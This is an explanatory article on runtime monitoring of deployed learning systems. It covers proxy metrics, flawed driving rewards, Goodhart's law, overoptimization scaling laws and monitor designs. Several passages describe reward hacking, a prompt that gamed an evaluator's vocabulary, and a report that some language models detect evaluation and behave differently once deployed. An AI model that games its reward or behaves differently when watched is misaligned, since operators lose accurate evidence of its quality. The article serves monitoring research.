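# Runtime monitoring of proxy metrics in deployed learning-based systems

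## Deployed learning systems and the measurements that stand in for their quality

Runtime monitoring means measuring a system while it is in service so that its operator notices when its behaviour or surroundings change for the worse. Engineers monitored ordinary software long before machine learning became common, but systems that learn from data are harder to monitor because their faults often produce no crash or error message. A fraud filter that has stopped catching fraud still returns a score for every payment. To detect the failure, the bank needs to know which payments were fraudulent, and it usually learns this late. Operators therefore log a proxy metric, a substitute they can measure immediately, and treat unexpected changes in it as a warning.

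### Policies, rewards and episodes

A policy is the trained rule by which a system chooses its actions or outputs. In a vehicle, the policy turns sensor readings into steering and braking. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model takes a series of steps, such as searching files or running code, to finish a task. Its policy turns the text so far into the next step. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a trip, a game of chess, or a customer's request from opening to close. The reward is a number the system collects during an episode, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward, averaged over many episodes, as large as possible.

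Predictive models fit this scheme loosely. Training a credit-scoring model usually means minimizing an error measure, which is equivalent to maximizing its negative, and each prediction is a one-step episode.

Consider an automated shuttle on a fixed route. Its developers chose this reward:

reward per trip = progress points − 2 × (hard brakes) − 100 × (contacts with an object)

The operator has a reference period, a stretch of accepted operation whose data define what is normal. In that period the shuttle earns 10 progress points and brakes hard once per trip, for a reward of 8. A trip with two hard brakes scores 6, and a trip with one hard brake and one contact scores −92. The developers designed this reward to produce a good policy in training. If the operator keeps computing it in service, it becomes one proxy metric among others. But the operator wants trips completed and no one hurt,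 and measurements of those outcomes are operational metrics.

The possible causes of a change in that score depend on whether the policy can change. A frozen policy keeps the parameters (the learned numbers inside the model) that it had at release. If a frozen shuttle's average falls from 8 to 7, the cause lies outside the policy: heavier traffic, a dirty sensor, worn brakes, a fault in the code that counts hard brakes, or chance. A frozen language model can still give different answers to the same prompt, because it usually picks its words partly at random, but the probability of each answer stays fixed.

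Other operators update the policy in service, either by letting it learn from new data or by installing new versions. An update is then another possible cause of the decline from 8 to 7, and the data from the reference period may come from a policy that is no longer running. A rise is also harder to interpret, because if the update trained the policy on the recorded reward, that reward may have gone up without any improvement in the service.

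### Why the outcome is missing at runtime

Delay in learning the true outcome is the most common reason for relying on proxy metrics. A bank typically learns that a card payment was fraudulent days or weeks later, when the customer complains. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its confirmed outcome the "blind period". It lasts months to years for insurance claims and years for some clinical predictions. Banks also validate software changes at length before installing them. Solozobov estimates that six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation.

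Some outcomes are known promptly but are very rare. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars had driven 220.6 million miles with no human driver through March 2026, with 0.01 crashes per million miles that caused a serious injury or death. The company's comparison with human drivers implies about three such crashes in all. If a software fault doubled the true rate, the next 220 million miles would bring about six, but chance alone would produce six or more at the old rate roughly one time in twelve. Crashes with any reported injury are more frequent, at 0.71 per million miles, which makes them useful to a large fleet but much less so to a small operator, since a single vehicle driving 100 miles a day would have one about every 39 years at that rate. These are company figures, though Waymo derives them from crash reports that it must file with the regulator.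 Its newer analysis, published in September 2026, covers over 270 million miles and has similar results.

The remaining obstacle is the cost of establishing the right answer, which in medicine often requires a specialist. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the labels (confirmed correct answers) needed after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". According to the paper, clinicians check models by hand and at irregular intervals, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline in performance. An average over all patients can also hide a decline in one group.

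Producing labels automatically reduces the need to label data by hand. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes work by Coombs and colleagues, who used a language model to extract diagnoses from anonymised radiology reports. They compared these diagnoses with the output of an imaging model, and clinical administrators inspected the disagreements. The extraction can also go wrong, so the monitor itself needs checking. According to the review, a clinical system's advice may also alter the outcome. If a model warns that a patient will deteriorate and staff treat the patient in time, the prediction will look wrong in the record.

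A proxy metric is useful only while it tracks the outcome. Hard braking may track collision risk well on the shuttle's present route but poorly on another. Solozobov introduced artificial changes into a public dataset of about 590,000 card transactions and tested a set of proxies on it, with simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The combined proxies caught every change that altered the transactions' recorded features but missed those that altered only which transactions were fraudulent. This is a serious gap for a bank, since fraudsters try to make their payments look like everyone else's.

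### Testing before release and reporting after harm

Operators have two other sources of evidence about quality, which provide information that proxy metrics do not. The first is testing before release, where testers choose the situations and can observe the outcome directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate.

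However, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of the variety of real use. They also cite evidence that some language models can detect when they are being evaluated, so those models may behave differently once deployed.

Incident reporting captures real outcomes, but only after harm has occurred. In the United States, the road-safety regulator NHTSA requires operators of automated vehicles to report crashes under a Standing General Order. Raw counts of such incidents are easy to misread. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares the number of recorded incidents with the distance driven. The monthly count rose slightly between 2014 and 2025, while incidents per million miles fell between December 2020 and November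 2024. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the comparison divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven in California alone. Still, it illustrates how a growing fleet can have more recorded incidents without becoming more dangerous per mile.

Runtime monitoring uses data from real service, as incident reporting does, but aims to give the operator time to act before harm occurs. If the shuttle's hard brakes double on Monday, the operator can lower its speed on Tuesday. The price is that the operator must act on a proxy. (Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement of a system after deployment, including field studies and incident tracking.)

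### False alarms and late detection

To turn a logged number into a warning, the operator sets a threshold, the value at which an alarm goes off. The alarm can fail by going off when nothing harmful has changed, which is a false alarm, or by going off late after a harmful change, perhaps too late to be useful. The time between the harmful change and the alarm is the detection delay.

A longer averaging window or a lower alarm threshold gives the shuttle's operator fewer false alarms but delays the true ones. Suppose a fault makes the shuttle brake hard twice a trip, which drops its score from 8 to 6, and the alarm goes off when the average score falls below 7. If the operator averages over the last thirty days, with the same number of trips each day, the alarm goes off on the sixteenth day of the fault, because fifteen bad days only bring the average down to exactly 7. A single-day average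 would set off the alarm on the first day, but it might also do so on the day of a street festival, when the shuttle is right to brake hard for people in the road.

Dolin and colleagues write the problem as a hypothesis test. Let M₀ be the model's performance before deployment, M₁ its performance afterwards, and τ the largest drop that the operator will tolerate. The two hypotheses are:

- H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ (any drop is tolerable)
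- H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ (the drop is too large)

The operator computes a test statistic T from a sample of each period and raises an alarm if T exceeds a critical value c. An alarm when H₀ is true is a Type I error, and no alarm when H₁ is true is a Type II error. If the shuttle's operator sets τ to one point, a real drop from 8 to 7.5 counts as tolerable, and an alarm about it is false. A monitor that runs every day has repeated chances to catch the same problem, so detection delay is often more informative than a single miss. M₀ and M₁ denote actual performance, which requires labels to measure. If the operator substitutes a proxy, a statistically valid test can still measure the wrong quantity.

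False alarms waste time, and Solozobov warns that they also wear down operators' trust in the monitor and can lead to needless retraining. Some researchers therefore try to build monitors that ignore harmless changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one such algorithm, D3M, which needs no labels from deployment and has statistical guarantees on both false alarms and missed failures. The guarantees hold only under certain assumptions. The detection rate also varied noticeably between runs in the experiments, so the algorithm needs careful tuning.

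### NIST AI 800-4 and the maturity of the methods

Rao and colleagues' report carries the number NIST AI 800-4. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation did the work. The centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025, for which the report lists 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from the NIST AI Consortium. Alongside these it reviewed the literature, starting from 23 papers and ending with 87. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team classified excerpts from the papers in the same way. Six categories of monitoring came out of this:

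| Category | Question it addresses |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

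Monitoring a shuttle's score or a fraud filter's output falls mainly under functionality. Here the participants seemed more troubled by how to measure than by what to measure. They asked how to set baselines and how far a system may depart from them before someone steps in. They also reported a shortage of reliable ground truth (confirmed outcomes to check against) and found it laborious to track performance over long periods. Detecting degradation and drift (a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes they lead to or the system's behaviour) appears as a separate barrier, and NIST's web announcement, *New Report*, lists it among the highlights. Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring as a whole are still "nascent".

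Participants in the workshops raised two concerns that apply directly to proxy metrics. Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Participants did not settle which measurements can carry over from testing to deployment and which need to change.

The report documents what practitioners find difficult and does not test any method. Its short passage on drift relies on a position paper by Dolin and colleagues and on participants' questions, such as how to tell when a model has become stale. The report focuses on generative AI but presents the concepts as relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

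Although the field has been called "nascent", detectors already exist. Solozobov cites a count of more than five hundred papers on drift detection, and a benchmark of more than 2,700 experimental configurations in which no detector did best across all types and speeds of drift. Operators seem to lack dependable guidance on which detector suits their system and whether the change it finds matters. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and practitioner literature, likewise describes a large but fragmented body of work, in which studies differ in what they monitor and in how they judge whether the monitoring succeeds. Practice may be even further behind. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

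## Why the training reward differs from what operators need to know

The training reward is convenient to monitor, since the developers have already written the code that computes it. The argument for relying on it runs like this:

1. The developers wrote the reward to express what they want from the system.
2. The policy was earning a high reward when the operator accepted it.
3. So if the reward stays steady in service, quality has stayed steady too.

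Contrary to this argument, an average of 8 points a trip may not mean the same thing in the shuttle's second year as it did in the reference period. Published reward functions often fail to express what their designers want, and training can raise a reward without improving the behaviour it is meant to measure. Even a sensible reward can hold steady while harm increases.

### Flaws in published driving rewards

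In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, in which a system tries actions and learns which ones earn reward. They studied ten in depth, usually writing to the authors for missing details, and applied eight sanity checks wherever they had enough information. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a flaw, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

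| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Points for behaviour that should help, rather than for outcomes | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| 2. Preference order | A worse trip scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards failed |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving outscores staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 failed |
| 4. Loopholes | Trained policies misbehave in ways that earn points | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
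| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the score | 10 of 10 failed |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count given |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Developers adjust the reward until the trained policy looks good | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or task definition | 9 of 10 papers |

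Knox and colleagues checked the preference order by scoring two imaginary drives, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car, but the crash scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions.

The risk-tolerance check asks how often a car could crash before its score fell to that of a parked car. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road-safety standards do not apply.)

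These were research projects, and a company's private rewards may be better. Some of the checks also depend on judgement, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge for those on reward shaping and missing attributes. However, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) reports similar problems. Most of the rewards it covers add up their terms, and nine papers leave out passenger comfort. A common design gives the same penalty for any collision, whether a scrape at low speed or a pedestrian hit at high speed, and treats a near miss like safe driving.

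Two of the papers in that review use rewards that penalize hard braking, which may conflict with safety. The shuttle's reward has this flaw. If a child runs into the road, the shuttle loses 2 points for braking hard, but nothing if it drives on and narrowly misses the child.

### The break-even point for contacts

The risk-tolerance check is easy to apply to the shuttle. Before any contacts, an average trip earns 8 points. If a fraction q of trips includes one contact, the average becomes

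average reward = 8 − 100q

A shuttle that stands still earns 0. Driving also earns 0 on average when q = 0.08, so this reward favors driving over standing still until contacts reach one per 12.5 trips, a rate no operator would accept.

Knox and colleagues state the check more generally. Take a safe default B, a successful trip C and a failed trip A, and find the probability of success p at which the default is worth exactly as much as the gamble:

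G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

G is the total reward for a trip. If standing still earns 0, a clean trip earns 8 and a trip with a contact earns −92, then p is 0.92, which again means contacts on 8% of trips.

To move the break-even point to one contact per 100,000 trips, the developers would have to raise the penalty from 100 points to 800,000. They may choose not to because the policy drives badly early in training, and a very large penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves.

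A shuttle trained with a small penalty for contacts may still be safe, because its policy scores best by avoiding them if it can do so without losing much reward elsewhere. But the penalty also determines how much each contact lowers the average reward, so a small penalty makes contacts harder to detect by monitoring that average. One contact per 100 trips lowers the shuttle's average by a single point, the same as one extra hard brake every second trip.

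### Goodhart's law

The shuttle was averaging 8 points when the operator accepted it, but that score is weaker evidence of quality because training had been raising it. Training favours whatever scores highly, which includes both good behaviour and behaviour that the reward overrates, and a more thorough search tends to find more of both. This is the mechanism behind Goodhart's law, the tendency of measures to fail once people optimize them.

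*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small numerical example. A language model can give three answers to a prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score, which is highest for answer C:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

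Before training, the reward correlates strongly with quality (about 0.88), because answer A scores higher than answer B on both measures and answer C hardly ever appears. But a policy that maximizes this reward gives answer C every time, which raises the average reward from 0.55 to 0.64 and lowers average quality from 0.74 to 0.40.

A correlation between reward and quality therefore holds only for the policy that produced the data. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a stated base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that such a correlation does not constrain the true reward for actions the base policy never takes. If the shuttle has always passed parked cars slowly, its logs contain no evidence about whether reward correlates with quality when it passes them fast.

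A reward-related failure is bad behaviour that arises because the reward favours it or fails to penalize it. In reward hacking, the system scores highly without doing the intended task, such as when a vehicle drives in circles to collect progress points repeatedly. (Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies the system is at fault for correctly optimizing a flawed reward.) The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) discusses overoptimization as part of the same problem. As optimization increases, the proxy score keeps improving while actual quality stalls and eventually declines.

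### Measuring overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline in language models. They studied reward models, which are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers. Collecting enough human choices would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices.

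The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

They plotted the gold score against K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy's answers have moved from those of the original. With d = √K, the gain R in gold score followed these curves:

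- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the early gain steeper, and a larger β makes overoptimization erode the gain sooner. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Beyond that point, the formula predicts worse answers than with no optimization. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held up to n = 60,000.

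Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall on its own. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent error that averages zero, and that both are normally distributed. Among answers with proxy score x, the average quality is

μ + (x − μ) × V / (V + N)

where μ is the average quality of all answers, V is the variance of quality and N is the variance of the error. If V and N are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. That is less than the score promised, but quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

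More training data and larger proxies reduced the problem. Penalizing movement away from the original policy did not raise the gold score at any given distance, so it had much the same effect as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings. The main limitation is that the experiment relied on a gold model, so it could not capture cases where people's choices differ from what they want.

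Later work has extended these results and found limits to them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization.

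Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. In a simplified model with normally distributed quality, they proved that the true gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of quality among answers, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of a set of random draws improves only slowly as the number of draws grows. Past a certain K, further optimization cannot increase the gain without more data.

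They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40%, and the best gold score at each M closely followed this slow growth. For the smallest proxies, however, growth in proportion to log M fitted the results about as well. The tests used neither human preferences nor actual policy training.

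The true reward does not always fall as a system optimizes a proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent crosses, with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward fell at some point as optimization increased in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, this percentage cannot be applied to rewards that people design. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues that found four possible patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline.

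The shuttle's operator therefore cannot tell from the reward alone whether training stopped before or after the peak. An average of 8 is a sound baseline only if the operator also measured trips completed, contacts and near misses during the reference period and found them acceptable.

### How a steady reward can hide a change in quality

Even if the operator confirmed that quality was good in the reference period, the reward could mislead later, partly because developers added terms to speed up learning. These terms, known as reward shaping, give points for behaviour that usually leads to good outcomes, since the outcomes themselves may come too late to teach the policy much. In the papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, shaping terms rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, keeping away from other vehicles or not changing lanes. If roadworks block a lane, a penalty for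 changing lanes lowers the reward even though the car is driving well.

Some shaping methods are mathematically guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee. It would not solve the monitoring problem, because it only covers which policy is best, and the shaping points still count toward the total. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately and reporting both totals.

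Discounting can also distort the record. During training, developers usually multiply each future reward by a factor slightly below 1, commonly 0.99, for every time step before it arrives, which makes learning easier. At ten steps a second, a contact one minute into a shuttle trip would lower the score calculated from the start of the trip by only 100 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.24 points. For tasks with a definite end, the undiscounted sum is generally considered the right measure. An operator who reuses the training code needs to check which total it reports.

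Some rewards depend on quantities that only a simulator can supply. The reward published with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, includes the increase in collision damage and the share of the car's area that overlaps the pavement. A simulator can compute both exactly. Abouelazm and colleagues note that collision damage is extremely difficult to calculate on a real road, and they consider speed at impact a more practical guide to severity. If the operator leaves out a term that cannot be measured, the score will not reflect changes in that term. A poor sensor has a similar but smaller effect. If the shuttle's bumper registers only half of all light contacts, the average penalty for a light contact falls to 50 points.

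Averaging can hide harm even when every term is correct. Suppose a failing sensor stops detecting some obstacles. The shuttle now brakes hard only once every two trips, but it hits something once every 100 trips:

10 − 2 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.01 = 8

The average is the same as in the reference period, although contacts have risen from none to one per 100 trips. Knox and colleagues give a similar example for progress points. One service always drops its passengers off halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second, although both earn the same average progress.

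### When an imperfect reward can still detect change

Arguably, a monitor only has to detect change. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still shows whether someone is gaining weight. Wahi similarly argues that, in optimization, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks every output correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring output does no harm.

To see when this reply holds, write the recorded reward as true quality plus an error, with both in the same units. Between two periods,

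change in recorded reward = change in quality + change in error

A constant error in the reward, however large, cancels out when an operator compares average rewards over time. The comparison therefore works when the error changes little relative to the change in quality that the operator wants to catch. A shuttle with a frozen policy may well meet this condition if its route, sensors and traffic stay the same. If worn brakes then make it stop harshly more often, its average reward drops, and the operator can see the drop even though the reward's penalty for contacts is far too small.

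The failing sensor breaks the condition because the change in error exactly offsets the loss of quality. Recording each reward term separately would expose the problem, since hard brakes fall while contacts appear. Separate terms help less on a new route or in unfamiliar weather, where nobody has checked how the reward relates to outcomes. Developers can also invalidate the comparison by changing the reward's weights. Because errors can offset a real decline, a steady reward is weaker evidence than a falling one. A fall gives the operator a reason to investigate, though the cause may be external, such as a street festival.

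Freezing the policy offers only partial protection, because other parts of the system can still optimize the score. For example, an operator might add software that generates ten possible manoeuvres and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. This is best-of-n sampling, and it can select manoeuvres that score well only because of errors in the reward, even though the policy's parameters stay the same. Changing a language model's prompt can have the same effect. Wahi describes a prompt change that raised a pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the evaluator's vocabulary, with no improvement in how precisely the system identified defects.

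If the operator keeps training the policy on the recorded reward, the error is likely to grow with each update. Karwowski and colleagues found that proxy and true reward usually rise together at first if they are not too far apart initially, so an early rise in the recorded reward may well reflect a real improvement. Only a measurement that training does not optimize can show when quality stops rising with the reward.

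## Which training-time measurements can be logged in production

Developers watch many numbers besides the reward while they train a policy. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide, describes twelve sets of them for language models alone. Some are useless once training is over. One is the ratio between an action's probability after an update and its probability before, which is always 1 for a frozen policy. Another is how often the model favours the better of two answers that people have already ranked, which can't be measured on customers' requests because they don't come with ranked answers.

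Other numbers do carry over to service, though each needs its own logs and misses some kinds of failure.

### The reward and its components

To recompute the reward, the operator runs the reward code on service logs. Most rewards are weighted sums:

reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

Each component c is a count or a measurement, and w is its weight. The shuttle's components are progress points, hard brakes and contacts, with weights of 1, −2 and −100. The operator has to record all three, along with the definition of each. If an engineer raises the deceleration threshold for a hard brake from 3 to 4 metres per second squared, the count will fall even if the driving stays the same.

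As with the failing sensor, changes in the components can cancel out in the total. Suppose the shuttle's progress rises from 10 to 11 points a trip and its hard brakes from 1 to 1.5:

- reference period: 10 − 2 × 1 = 8
- now: 11 − 2 × 1.5 = 8

Hard braking has risen by half, but the average total can't reveal this. An operator can calculate the total from stored components but can't recover the components from the total. Storing the components for each trip also helps, because an average of 1.5 hard brakes could mean that every trip has become slightly rougher, or that nine trips in ten are unchanged and the tenth has six hard brakes.

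The training reward for a language model often combines a score for the answer with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The software that von Csefalvay describes logs both parts as well as the total. If the score and the penalty both rise by 0.3, the total stays the same even though the model has changed.

In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) describe a robot that assembles sandwiches. The original policy completed 13 of 20 sandwiches and never picked up an ingredient it had already placed. After further training on human corrections, the robot completed 14 of 20 but did so four times. If only completed sandwiches had been logged, the robot would have appeared to improve slightly. Neither difference is firm, because the numbers are small and the two policies ran in separate sessions. However, the repeated picks persisted when the researchers changed the mix of training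 data, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

Separate components still miss any outcome that has no term in the reward, such as passenger comfort in some driving rewards.

### Scores from reward models and language-model judges

No one can write a formula that measures how good a language model's answers are, so developers use a reward model or a judge, which is a language model that grades answers according to written instructions. Either can run on service logs if the operator keeps each request and the full answer. The operator should also log the version of the scoring model and, for a judge, its instructions, because a change in either can shift the average score.

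A reward model's scores have no natural zero. In the usual design, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An output that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. An average score of 2.1 therefore means little by itself, and the operator cannot compare it with an average from a different reward model.

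A rising score may reflect better answers, easier requests or a bias in the scoring. The best-known bias is towards length. Many reward models and judges give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text adds nothing. Judges that compare two answers often rate the first one higher, and some give higher scores to text generated by the same model as the judge. A judge may also give higher scores to particular wording, as in Wahi's example of a prompt that copied the evaluator's vocabulary.

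Operators can check for some of these biases by running each comparison a second time with the order reversed, and by logging answer length next to the score. Von Csefalvay suggests investigating if the average length moves more than 30% from its baseline during training. An operator could also apply this rule of thumb to updates made after deployment.

A small random sample of human labels can correct a biased judge. The method of Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, in its simplest form, estimates the error rate as

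judge's error rate on unlabelled answers + (true error rate − judge's error rate), both measured on labelled answers

Suppose the judge marks 10% of a large batch as wrong. In a sample of 200 that people also check, people find 28 errors (14%) and the judge finds 18 (9%). The corrected estimate is 10% + (14% − 9%) = 15%. The correction works on average even for a poor judge, as long as the labelled sample comes from the same traffic. But a poor judge makes the estimate noisier, so the full method gives its scores less weight when they track true errors badly.

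The combined method improved modestly on labels alone. In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200, and its running average error crossed the tolerated level at step 280. With one labelled and fifteen unlabelled answers per step, the combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for labels alone. When the weight on the judge was fixed, the alarm came at step 528 with the weakest judge and step 461 with GPT-4.1. In another test, on increasingly noisy images, the combined method raised an alarm about 160 steps after the harmful change, while a monitor without any true labels never raised one during the experiment.

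### Divergence from a reference policy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Gao and colleagues used to measure how far optimization had moved a language model, can also compare policies in service. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref in the same situation,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

where the sum runs over all possible actions a. Suppose that on approaching a crossing, the reference policy slows down half the time and keeps its speed half the time. A new version slows down 80% of the time:

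0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

If the new version slowed down only 20% of the time, the divergence would also be 0.193. The divergence measures how much behaviour has changed but not whether the change is an improvement. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.223, so values are comparable only if the operator always uses the same order.

To compute the divergence, the operator needs the policy's inputs and the probabilities that both policies give to each action. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so developers take answers the current model produced, add up the differences in log probability word by word, and average over many answers. This takes extra compute because the reference model must run on the same text.

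An operator who updates the policy can measure the divergence between each new version and the accepted one. For a frozen policy, this divergence is zero apart from rounding, so a larger value points to a deployment error, such as a server running an old version. The divergence between a frozen language model and the same model before reinforcement learning varies with the requests. A rise suggests that customers are asking more of the questions on which training changed the model most.

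A low divergence does not rule out reward hacking. Von Csefalvay cites a finding that limiting divergence may not prevent reward hacking if the reward model occasionally makes very large errors. A small shift towards answers that the reward model greatly overrates can be enough to cause it.

Some robot monitors compare a policy with its own recent behaviour, so they don't need a second policy. Many robots plan a short sequence of movements and then plan again before finishing it, so consecutive plans overlap. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor called Sentinel, which looks for erratic behaviour by measuring how much the overlapping parts differ.

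*SAFE* (2025) tested this measure on simulated household tasks using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run looks worse than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The measure scored about 0.84 for one robot policy but 0.47 for another on the same tasks. The test sampled only 10 plans at a time, while the method's developers had used 256, so it may understate the method's performance. Even so, operators should not assume that a metric that works for one policy will work for another.

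### Value estimates and temporal-difference errors

Many training methods produce a value estimate, V(s), which predicts the total reward still to come from situation s. For a shuttle halfway through an ordinary trip, V(s) might be 4 points. The operator can log this number at every step, and a sudden fall may be a sign of trouble before any reward is lost.

The temporal-difference (TD) error compares the prediction with what happened one step later:

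δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the new situation, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if there is no discounting. Suppose the shuttle's value is 5. Over the next stretch, the shuttle gains one progress point and brakes hard once, for a reward of −1. Its value is then 4. The TD error is −1 + 4 − 5 = −2, so the stretch went two points worse than predicted. If the estimate is accurate, TD errors average zero. Persistently negative errors suggest that the road, the vehicle or the policy has changed since the estimate was trained.

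An average TD error near zero does not prove that the value estimate is accurate. If the estimate is 3 points too high throughout the trip and there is no discounting, the excess cancels between V(s) and V(s′) at every step except the last, when no future reward remains. The whole mistake then appears as a single TD error of −3, which a log that omits the end of the trip will miss.

Theoretical results also show this weakness. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) shows that the TD error, averaged over everything that could happen next, equals the Bellman error, which measures how far the estimate is from being self-consistent. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) proves that the Bellman error is zero for every situation and action only if the values are exactly right, but argues that it is a poor substitute for the actual error in the values. Measuring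 that error directly requires waiting until the trip ends and comparing the prediction with the reward collected.

Experiments suggest that value estimates can help predict failures, at least in familiar conditions. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on Q-values, which estimate the future reward for each available action, and tested it on 1,000 runs of each of three simulated tasks. The classifier predicted all 99 safety violations in a pole-balancing task, with 11 false alarms, and all 132 in a task where a car climbs a hill, with 2 false alarms. On a simulated motorway, it predicted 40 of 59 violations and raised 46 false alarms, more than half of its total alarms.

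Results on real robots are a reason for more caution. *Mulligan* (2026) describes a value estimate for a robot that inserts a marker. With further training, its AUROC reached 1.000 on runs from the training data but fell on two sets of held-out runs, from 0.943 to 0.897 and from 0.910 to 0.862. These figures use the average value over the last quarter of each run, when failure may already be visible. An estimate can also score well by telling easy situations from hard ones, even if it cannot tell a good action from a bad one. The researchers found that recorded data could not settle close comparisons between policies, which required trials on the robot.

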